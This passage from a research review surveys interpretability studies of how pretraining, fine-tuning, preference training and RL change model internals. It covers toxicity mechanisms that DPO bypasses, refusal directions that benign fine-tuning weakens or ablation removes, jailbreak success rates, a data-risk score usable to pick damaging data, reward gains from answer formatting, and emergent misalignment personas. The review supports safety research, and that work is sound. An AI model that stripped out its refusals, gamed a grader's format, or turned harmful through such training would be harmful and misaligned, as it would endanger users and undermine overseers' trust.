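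After post-training, the model given misaligned examples was also less misaligned than the one trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues describe, in which a bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it. But Tice and colleagues didn't measure internal representations, so they can't say whether the model had a cleaner concept of misalignment. They also had only one training run per condition.

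*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked the internal directions for four character traits and found them within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining. Steering with these early directions still largely worked after post-training. The paper did not change the pretraining data, and it leaves open which data shapes the directions.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) searched web text for the documents that most strongly activate features linked to misaligned personas. Fine-tuning on those documents did not make models coherently misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic conversations based on them did to some extent. These results link the features to text that activates them, but don't show that the text created the features.

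An obvious next step would be to apply the persona-vector method to Tice and colleagues' four models. If the added documents changed how the models represent an AI assistant's behavior, the direction for a trait such as deceptiveness, or the assistant's position along it, should differ between models.

### Almost no internal measurements during training

| Study | Change to the pretraining data | Internal measurements | When |
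|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Share of toxic text | Probes and nearest tokens | Finished models |
| Sam and colleagues | Starting point of safety material | Probes at three layers | Finished models |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Removal of biothreat text | None | Finished models, behaviour only |
| Tice and colleagues | Text about AI | None | Some checkpoints and finished models, behaviour only |

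None of these four experiments tracked internal representations across checkpoints. Two measured them only in finished models. One tested behaviour at checkpoints late in training, and found that the model given misaligned examples throughout seemed to become more aligned during the last phase of pretraining, even as it received more of them. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, and researchers are unlikely to find one from behavioural scores alone.

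Smaller experiments show that measuring a model's internals can reveal changes before its performance improves. Barez and colleagues describe work by Zucchet and colleagues on how models learn facts. Performance stayed on a long plateau before rising, and attention circuits for recalling facts formed during that plateau. How often different people and things appeared in the data affected the plateau.

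Large studies have few runs because each run takes so much compute, about 20,000 hours on H100 chips in the case of Tice and colleagues. Compute explains less well why these studies lack internal measurements. Researchers could fork a training run from a checkpoint, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, replace the toxic text, and run probes and steering tests at every saved step. But if toxicity directions form as early as the persona directions in OLMo-3, the fork would have to start very near the beginning of training, where public checkpoints are often scarce.

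## What do supervised, preference and reinforcement training change inside the model?

After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning make it more reliable at both, using far less data than pretraining. They might do this by building new mechanisms, or by changing when and how strongly the model uses mechanisms it already has. The difference matters for safety because a model that has only stopped using a mechanism still contains it.

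The two hypotheses predict different results when researchers compare checkpoints:

| Measurement | New mechanism | Old mechanism, used differently |
|---|---|---|
| Features behind the new behaviour | Absent at first, then grow | Present at first, then fire more or less |
| Refitted probe for the information the behaviour needs | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays flat |
| Steering the starting model along those features | Little effect | Produces the behaviour |
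| Repeated attempts by the starting model at problems the trained model solves | Keep failing | Sometimes succeed |

A model can also fall in between, for instance by letting an old representation trigger a new behaviour.

### Dimensionality from pretraining to reinforcement learning

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) measures how widely a model's activations spread across dimensions at every stage of training. The researchers ran 15,000 passages of web text through checkpoints of Pythia (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion), and took the last layer's activation at the final token of each passage. They used the variance along each axis to calculate RankMe, the effective number of dimensions. A second measure, αReQ, describes how quickly the variance falls off from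 the largest axis to the smallest. If the variance along the i-th largest axis is proportional to i^(−α), the tenth axis has a tenth of the first one's variance when α = 1 and a hundredth when α = 2, so a low α means that the activations spread over many dimensions.

During pretraining, the dimensionality of the models' representations collapsed while the learning rate was ramping up, then expanded two- to threefold, then shrank again. During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Accuracy on a test of factual questions rose mostly during the later contraction. All three phases also appeared in a tiny linear model, but only when some tokens were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens.

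For the later stages, the team used Tülu-3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO, a common form of preference training), and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is right. RankMe rose during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, a pattern the team calls "entropy-seeking", and fell steadily during RLVR, which it calls "compression-seeking".

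The contraction coincided with a loss of variety. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR solved more problems than the starting model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but the starting model solved more when each had 256.

These results don't establish that supervised and preference training add mechanisms while RLVR only narrows the use of old ones. A model could learn something new while its RankMe score falls. The stages also used different data and ran in a fixed order. RLVR needs tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and narrow data might shrink the dimensionality of the representations under any training method. Someone could test this by making two copies of the model before RLVR, then training one with RLVR and fine-tuning the other on correct solutions to the same problems. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings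 as primarily correlational.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model, one each on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. After 2,000 examples of logical inference, the activations at layer 22 of 26 still had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original model's, but the SAE features computed from them had a similarity of 0.557. The mathematics and refusal copies diverged less, with feature similarities of about 0.71 at that layer.

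Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.96 can still differ quite a lot. If they have equal length, they are 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. That difference could include changes to many features.

Chopra also reports, on weak evidence, that safety training is unusual because it acts mainly on early layers. The refusal copy had 30 flipped features (features that switched on or off) at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while none of the other copies had more at layer 7 than at layer 22. These totals mostly reflect the method of analysis. Chopra found the main directions in which the activations had moved, kept those that flipped unusually many features, and listed the ten most-flipped features for each, so the 30 features come from three directions and the 10 from one. The feature cosines suggest a larger change at the later layer, since in the refusal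 copy they fell to 0.707 at layer 22 but only to 0.898 at layer 7.

In a more informative experiment, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) steered a model before and after fine-tuning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* studies backtracking, in which a model working through a problem stops, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained to reason by imitating the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They ran the same reasoning texts through both models and averaged the activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each case of backtracking. They then subtracted the overall average to get a direction for each model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74.

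Steering with either direction made the reasoning model backtrack more but never made the original model backtrack. So the original model already represented something that tends to precede backtracking, and fine-tuning connected that representation to the behaviour, which is the in-between case.

The direction had little effect on the word "Wait" when the researchers projected it directly onto the vocabulary, so it did not simply make that word more likely. However, it was active in much of the text, including places without backtracking, and adding random noise also produced some extra "Waits". Ward and colleagues conclude that they found one part of the mechanism in one model. The original model was also reading text that the reasoning model had written, so it may not compute the same thing when writing its own.

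Behavioural evidence also suggests that fine-tuning can draw on mechanisms that pretraining has built but the model doesn't yet use. Sun and Dredze (2024, *Amuro & Char*) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from throughout pretraining and found that further pretraining could improve the model in ways that appeared only after fine-tuning.

### Preference training and toxicity

The clearest case of a mechanism surviving training comes from work on toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, an older 355-million-parameter model, less toxic. DPO trains on pairs of continuations, here a harmless one (y⁺) and a toxic one (y⁻), with the loss

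L = −log σ(β [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

where p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference, and σ squashes the result to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the harmless continuation more than the original model did.

The team looked for toxicity in the feed-forward layers, whose output is a sum over neurons:

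output = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = g(kᵢ · x)

Each neuron i adds a fixed vector vᵢ, scaled by a strength mᵢ. A simple nonlinear function g determines mᵢ from how well the incoming activation x matches another fixed vector, kᵢ. Some of the vectors vᵢ promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's activations made its output less toxic.

DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left the toxic vectors in place. Every part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original weights. The toxic neurons fired less because many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved x away from the region that triggers them. When the researchers made those neurons easier to trigger again, toxicity returned to its original level. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the mechanism instead of removing it.

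In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured how much of DPO's effect came from lowering the activations of the toxic neurons. They set only those neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO, then measured toxicity again. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons pushed less towards toxicity and the others pushed more, for a net reduction.

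The paper sorts every neuron whose push towards toxicity fell during DPO into four groups, according to whether its vector points towards toxicity and whether it was positively active before training. It reports that applying DPO's changes to all four groups matches or beats DPO, but this did better than DPO in two models and slightly worse in the other two. The result shows that the effect is widely distributed, but it doesn't identify four separate mechanisms, because the groups follow from the two sorting criteria.

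Both teams found that the weights hardly changed, and both suspect that this is because DPO discourages the model from straying far from the original. Yang and colleagues add that such a thin layer of changes may be easy to disrupt. (Whether the same is true of refusals is a separate question.)

Other preference methods can have different effects. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six preference methods in three families of open models, using probes, SAEs and crosscoders. DPO and a related method, ORPO, rotated and weakened features, while PPO and SimPO largely preserved the original geometry. The changes also varied between model families. The rotation under DPO is compatible with DPO barely changing the weights, since small changes in many layers can add up to a noticeable rotation in the activations.

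Preference training may strengthen features that have little to do with values. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trained an adapter to lower a preference loss by turning SAE features up or down in two Gemma-2 models. The adapter increased the share of active features related to style by about 150% in the 2-billion-parameter model and 256% in the 9-billion-parameter one, and reduced the share related to alignment by 43% and 54%. These results suggest that human preferences favor style strongly enough for a model to lower the loss mainly by changing how it writes. The experiment can't detect new mechanisms, because the adapter could only adjust existing features.

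### Reinforcement learning

Many researchers think RLVR works by "sharpening". On this view, the starting model can already solve the problems, and training makes it more likely to produce a good solution on the first try. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested this on 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, saved every 200 steps from step 200 to step 2,600 of RLVR.

First-try accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more problems out of 128. Tülu-3.1, in contrast, solved fewer problems with many attempts after RLVR, but the arithmetic test was so easy that a similar loss would have been hard to see.

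To look for internal change, Bangera and Gupta planted an error in an early step of the model's correct solutions and let the model continue. They either added 3 to a number, swapped an operator or multiplied a result. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to detect the error from the activation at a number in a later step that depended on the corrupted one. For the added 3, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 checkpoints, a range of 0.042, which is smaller than the margin of error on a single score (about ±0.044). Results for the other two errors were similarly flat.

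A flat line can mean that nothing changed or that the method can't detect change. As a positive control, Bangera and Gupta used the same procedure to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. The probe had an AUROC of 0.93 at the answer token but was close to chance at the intermediate reasoning steps. It was also at chance in the model's input layer, so it was not relying on the words themselves. The procedure could therefore detect effects of training at the answer token.

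This makes the flat result more convincing, but the control tests for any shift in the activations, while the claim is about how clearly the model represents errors. Refitted probes also can't detect the kind of rotation Nabi found after reinforcement learning. Bangera and Gupta suggest that an error detector fitted before RLVR should keep working throughout, but only a fixed probe could test that.

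The gain was only 3.3 percentage points, so there was little improvement for an internal change to explain. The experiment shows that one small model could get slightly better at arithmetic without representing these errors more clearly. It doesn't show whether those representations would also stay the same after a large gain in reasoning.

The first checkpoint may also come too late. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that most of the change in their model happened within 50 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics and saved 13 checkpoints between steps 0 and 600. They then trained a single SAE on activations from all of them, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout, and defined

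drift of feature f = its mean firing strength at the end − its mean firing strength at the start

Only about ten features changed substantially. About 86% of the total increase in firing came in the first 50 training steps. The largest drift at layer 27, near the output, was more than four times the largest at layer 6. The features that grew mostly responded to arithmetic operators, line breaks, the start of a new step and the markers around formulas, while those that shrank responded to things like units and the objects in a problem.

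These changes make sense given the reward, which required the answer to be both correct and inside a particular tag or box. Du and colleagues scored correctness and formatting separately. They also steered the original model at layer 27 by adding the directions of the features that had grown:

| Model | Correct and properly marked | Correct, marked or not | Answer marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
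| Original, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The model's accuracy more than tripled on the measure used for the reward, but it rose by 3.3 points, well within the margin of error, when the researchers ignored formatting. Steering the original model had much the same effect as training it, although the table uses the best of four steering strengths. The strongest ruined the output. Steering along random directions did not produce the same peak.

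This is good evidence of reuse, but mostly reuse of the simple skill of marking an answer where the grader looks for it. A study that measured only the rewarded score could easily have reported a large gain in mathematics.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything to reasoning?

Longer training did improve the arithmetic. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, Du and colleagues' model answered 40.8% of problems correctly, counting both marked and unmarked answers, compared with 30.0% for the original model in the same test.

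The original model may still have been able to produce those answers. In an experiment with a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the team picked 29 grade-school problems that it got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but solved after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 at least once when given 64 attempts at each. It succeeded on an average of 23.5% of attempts, too often for lucky guesses to explain most of the successes. But these were easy problems, and a rare correct solution from the original model doesn't show that it solved the problem the same way as the trained model.

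Reinforcement learning may have added more on harder problems. In another comparison, Du and colleagues put a few worked examples in the original model's prompt. On grade-school problems, this raised accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that the trained model achieved without examples. On the harder MATH-500 set, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the gain from training, which reached 61.4%. A better prompt might have recovered more of that gain.

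The team also found a small set of features that seemed to matter for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features had almost no effect. Forcing the arithmetic features on in the original model raised its accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The features stayed active in the trained model as it worked through a problem but faded in the original model, so training may have added something that keeps these existing features active.

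Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to reproduce a reasoning model's performance. They generated text with the original model and steered it with directions for different kinds of reasoning step, using a reasoning model to select each step. In one case this recovered roughly 76% of the reasoning model's performance. The share differed greatly between models trained with reinforcement learning and models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, so findings about one kind may not apply to the other. The backtracking model that Ward and colleagues studied was trained by imitation.

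*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues for a more thorough reorganisation. It treats a model's reasoning as a series of switches between hidden states, inferred from how activations change during an answer. In models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning training produced more distinct patterns of switching, and transplanting those patterns into the original models improved their performance on difficult problems. These results are compatible with reuse, because a model could organise its reasoning very differently while carrying out each step with mechanisms it already had.

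Part of the disagreement therefore comes from what researchers measure. Using a probe at a single token, they can find that information is as easy to read as before but miss a change in the order in which the model uses it. Measurements over a whole answer can detect the new order but don't show whether the individual steps are new. The toxicity and formatting results are more convincing than most because researchers reversed or reproduced the change in behaviour by intervening on particular components. They have done this for only part of the gain in reasoning.

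Failing to find new features is also only weak evidence that none exist. Du and colleagues' SAE left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so it could have missed a new feature. They describe a synthetic benchmark, with features known in advance, for testing whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but report no results from it.

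## What changes inside when fine-tuning weakens refusals?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open chat models on ordinary public datasets, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 0.7% of these requests originally and between 34% and 59% after LoRA fine-tuning on instruction-following data. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems or medical exam questions usually made little difference, though the mathematics data weakened refusals in one model. For the same model and data, results differed by up to 26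 points between random seeds.

Researchers have to look at the activations to tell whether the model has stopped recognising harmful requests or still recognises them and answers anyway, because the refusal rate doesn't distinguish the two.

### The refusal direction

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recount in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). The direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at one layer, near the end of the prompt. Removing it from the activations (ablation) almost stopped the models from refusing, and adding it induced refusals.

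Fine-tuning could weaken refusals through this direction in at least three ways. Harmful requests might activate it less strongly. The direction might rotate, so that refusal depends on a different one. Or harmful requests might activate the original direction as before, but later layers might no longer turn that activation into a refusal.

| What happened | Gap between harmful and harmless requests along the original direction | Cosine between the original and re-estimated directions | Effect of adding the original direction |
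|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker activation | Shrinks | Near 1 | Restores refusals |
| Rotation | Shrinks | Falls | Weaker than adding the new direction |
| Loss of control | Unchanged | Near 1 | Little or none |

Re-estimating the refusal direction after fine-tuning distinguishes weaker activation along that direction from a rotation of the direction itself. Only intervening on the direction can show whether it has lost control over refusals. All three changes can occur in the same model.

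### Chat models still recognise harmful requests

Cao and colleagues fitted harmfulness probes to each original model and kept them fixed when testing the fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer, which is part of the formatting that marks the start of the model's turn. At each position, they measured the gap between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests and compared it with the gap in the original model.

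At the end of the request, the probes retained 97 to 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests in all 138 models, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, they retained a median of 87% in models that still refused and 38% in models with weakened refusals. The representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless requests, which stayed where they were. Representations of the requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest.

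Refitted probes retained 67% in the models with weakened refusals, so they recovered only part of the loss. This is evidence for both rotation and weaker activation.

Any fine-tuning is likely to change the model's representation at the last token before the answer, because the model computes its first word there. As a control, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe for request length. It also lost separation at that token, retaining 72% in models that kept their refusals and 58% in models whose refusals weakened, but the harmfulness probe tracked refusals much more closely. The near-perfect results at the end of the request depend partly on the test set. On requests from other sources, the probes retained a median of 84% of the separation at that position in the weakened models, compared with 46% just before the answer.

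The internal change came early in training. In the 22 LoRA runs with saved checkpoints that ended with weakened refusals, the median separation before the answer had halved after 25 of the 200 steps. By then, harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. In seven of the eight models, the separation at step 25 already distinguished every run that would end with weakened refusals from every run that wouldn't. But no single threshold works for all models. Some versions of Gemma that had barely become more compliant retained 42 to 50% of their separation, less than the 57 to 76% retained by versions of Qwen3-32B that had clearly become more compliant.

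Guard models, which are built only to screen text for safety, may behave differently. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning destroyed their safety representations themselves, and attributes the damage to how concentrated those representations are. The paper recommends monitoring guard models with CKA, but CKA can stay high after a concept disappears, so it might miss this damage.

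### Drift and what happens when training penalises it

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured the rotation of the refusal direction directly. They fine-tuned three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for ten epochs (passes through the data) on a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue. At successive checkpoints, they re-estimated the refusal direction at every layer and calculated its cosine with the original. The direction drifted throughout training, but most sharply in the first epoch, when the loss was high and the updates were probably largest. In all three models, it drifted strongly in layers near the output.

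To test whether drift causes the loss of refusals, they added a penalty called ProCon to the training objective:

L = L₀ + α Σ |r̂ · xₜ − r̂ · x₀|

L₀ is the ordinary loss, r̂ is the original refusal direction scaled to length one, and x₀ and xₜ are the activations for the same training token at the start and at step t. The sum runs over layers and answer tokens. The penalty limits how far activations move along the original direction. It doesn't act on the angle of the re-estimated directions, but they also rotated less.

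The table gives the average success rate of six sets of harmful prompts, including some designed to get around refusals:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Moderate penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty early, then none | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
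| Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning. In Llama 2, the safety examples alone lowered the attack success rate to 35.3%, and adding the penalty lowered it further. The scoring was crude, since it counted an attack as successful unless the answer contained a stock phrase from a list, but a second measure using GPT-4o as the judge gave broadly similar results.

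Du, Fan and colleagues take this as strong support for their view that drift is a cause. It is better evidence than a correlation, and the advantage of applying the penalty early fits the timing of the drift. But a strong early penalty may protect refusals by limiting how much the model changes overall. Penalising movement along an unrelated direction by the same amount would help separate the two explanations.

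A defence can also reduce drift without targeting it. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning rotated directions for harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees. With a defence called SafeHold, which does not optimise angles, they rotated by 20.4 degrees, and the models were much more likely to begin their responses with a refusal.

### Refusal may not be a single direction

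Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. These regions, which they call concept cones, had up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, estimated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. Cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the directions may share a common core.

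This makes a drift curve for a single direction harder to interpret. Suppose refusal has two components of equal strength at right angles, and the estimated direction lies halfway between them. If fine-tuning removes only one component, the estimated direction turns by 45 degrees and its cosine with the original falls to 0.71, although neither component has rotated. The curve would look the same if the whole mechanism had rotated by 45 degrees. The direction could also move a long way inside a cone without changing refusals. The cosine also depends on which harmful prompts the researcher uses, since different categories give different directions.

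Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, therefore track a cone. They measure how strongly harmful requests activate the original model's refusal subspace (the space that the cone's k directions span), then estimate the subspace again at later checkpoints and calculate

drift = 1 − (cos θ₁ + … + cos θₖ) / k

where the θs are the angles between the old and new subspaces, starting with the pair of directions that match most closely. Exchanging one direction for another within the same subspace leaves this measure at zero. They also measure interference, the fraction of an update's length that lies inside the refusal subspace. With five dimensions out of 4,096, a random update would score about 0.035.

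As training went on in their main experiment, harmful requests activated the subspace less, the subspace rotated, interference grew, and the model answered more harmful requests. This was a stress test in which they deliberately trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful examples, so the curves are weaker evidence of what harmless data does.

Their defence, RefusalGuard, freezes the model's weights and trains small modules that edit its activations. It adds a penalty proportional to ‖P(h′ − h)‖², where h and h′ are the activation before and after the edit and P keeps only the part of the change inside the refusal subspace. Changes outside that subspace are not penalised. After the stress test, harmful prompts succeeded 1 to 3% of the time on two models, compared with 68 to 75% after ordinary LoRA training. The protected models scored 6 to 10 points lower than the LoRA models on tests of mathematics,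 science and general instructions. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri call this loss modest, but it might matter to a developer who is fine-tuning a model to improve its mathematics.

### Does staying close to the original direction keep a model safe?

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. To protect refusals, they mixed in 500 stored examples, 350 of them harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. This is called replay. The examples can enter the training objective in two ways:

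L = L(task) + β L(stored answers) + α (difference from the original model's outputs)²

With only the β term, which amounts to supervised replay, the model learns to give the stored answers. With only the α term, known as distillation, it learns to reproduce the original model's output scores on the same examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran every combination and averaged the results over three task orders.

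| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused | Cosine with original direction | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 1 | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 0.737 | −29% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 0.718 | 19% |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 0.976 | 32% |
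| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 1 | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 0.891 | 65% |
| Llama, supervised replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 0.827 | 6% |
| Llama, distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 0.995 | 71% |

The cosine is a poor guide to safety. In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and supervised replay rotated the direction by nearly the same amount, but one model answered 69.6% of harmful requests and the other 1.0%. Mistral had answered half of all harmful requests before this training, and distillation preserved that behaviour by keeping the direction almost fixed. But behaviour can change even when the cosine stays high. With both kinds of replay, the cosine was 0.960, yet Mistral answered only 7.1% of harmful requests.

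The distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests isn't a reliable sign of weakened refusals either. It fell by 28% in Mistral and 12% in Llama after training on the tasks alone. But it also fell by 16% in Mistral and 9% in Llama after supervised replay, which made both models refuse more.

For the last column, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed each model's own re-estimated direction. In Llama after supervised replay, this eliminated only 6% of refusals, and the result held across three seeds. The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but it now had little effect on whether the model refused. This was the clearest loss of the direction's control over refusal in these experiments, even though the model refused more than before. They caution that refusal may have moved to another direction or layer, since they tested one layer and 60 prompts.

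Llama's refusals weakened after training on the tasks alone, but ablation still removed 65% of those that remained, about the same share as in the original model. This is evidence against a loss of control as the explanation, at least for Llama. Mistral's figure is negative because it refused more prompts after ablation, but it had refused only about 9 of the 60 beforehand, so two or three additional refusals are enough to produce that figure.

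Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, describe a change between weaker activation and a loss of control. They projected each layer's activations onto the vocabulary to see which words the model favoured for starting its response. After harmless fine-tuning, support for words that begin a refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but support for words that begin a compliant response grew earlier and ended higher. A few safety examples could restore refusals, which also suggests that much of the refusal mechanism had survived.

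They then swapped activations between the original and fine-tuned models and found that the final layer mainly determines whether the model refuses or complies. This is partly true by construction, because the model computes its first word directly from that layer's activation. Cao and colleagues found that the change before the answer was visible by the halfway layer in five of their eight models.

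### Following the weights and scoring the data

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, looked for directions in the weights instead of the activations. They trained one copy of a model on unsafe answers and gave another extra preference training for safety. Subtracting the original weights from each gave a danger direction and a safety direction. They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and measured its progress along each direction v:

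pₜ = (θₜ − θ₀) · v̂

where θ₀ and θₜ are the weights at the start and at step t, and v̂ is v scaled to length one.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, moved its weights steadily along two separately constructed danger directions, while their projection on the safety direction stayed near zero. A reward model's safety score for the answers fell from about 5 to below 1. Most of the movement in the weights came before the sharpest drop in the score. The danger projection had reached about 6 by the time the score had dropped to 4, and the score then fell sharply even though the weights were moving more slowly. The danger projections also rose in two Llama models and on a second dataset, though the delayed drop in the score did not appear in every case.

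Some of the movement along the danger directions could reflect what any supervised fine-tuning does, such as teaching the model to answer directly. Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning both to build these directions and to train on the harmless data, but they used preference training to build the safety direction. Moving the weights along a danger direction did make the model less safe, but harmless fine-tuning also has that effect. A direction built from a different harmless dataset would provide a baseline.

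They used the same directions to score individual training examples. For an example z, they calculated the update that a single training step on z would make to each weight matrix m, scaled it to length one to get uₘ(z), and added up

score(z) = Σₘ uₘ(z) · (v̂ₘ(danger) − v̂ₘ(safety))

A high score means training on the example would move the weights more towards the unsafe model than towards the safer one. The method resembles TracIn but uses a direction in place of a test example. Without the scaling, examples with short answers tended to score highest whether or not they did much harm.

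Wang and colleagues tested the scores by fine-tuning a separate model on each of five sets of 1,000 examples from different parts of the ranking. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the share of harmful questions that received unsafe answers fell from 71% for the riskiest set to 29%, 10%, 7% and 3% for progressively safer sets. Harm decreased at every step down the ranking in 10 of 12 such tests. A simpler method, which used a reward model to rate the safety of each example, separated the riskiest set from the safest almost as well (by 44 points on average, against 50) but usually put the sets between them in the wrong order.

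Scores from Qwen3-8B also ranked the sets correctly for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions and for a Llama model, so a developer could screen data with a small model before training a large one. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could use the same scores to choose the most damaging data.

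## Can internal measurements reveal emergent misalignment as it develops?

A model with emergent misalignment gives harmful answers to harmless questions, whereas a model with weakened refusals answers requests that it should decline. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered as well as the code itself.

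One popular explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because imitating it helps the model predict that advice, and the model then behaves badly on every topic. If this is right, researchers should be able to find a representation of the character inside the model before fine-tuning and watch it grow stronger during fine-tuning.

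### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activation space that correspond to character traits such as evil. To compute one, the researchers have a language model write prompts that encourage or discourage the trait. The model under study then answers questions under both kinds of prompt. The researchers filter the answers and subtract the average activation for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

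Nghiem and colleagues found their harmlessness direction in much the same way, except that they read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. During fine-tuning, researchers can measure drift along the vector in the usual way. Chen's team used persona vectors to monitor changes in character, screen training data and steer models during training.

### The toxic persona feature

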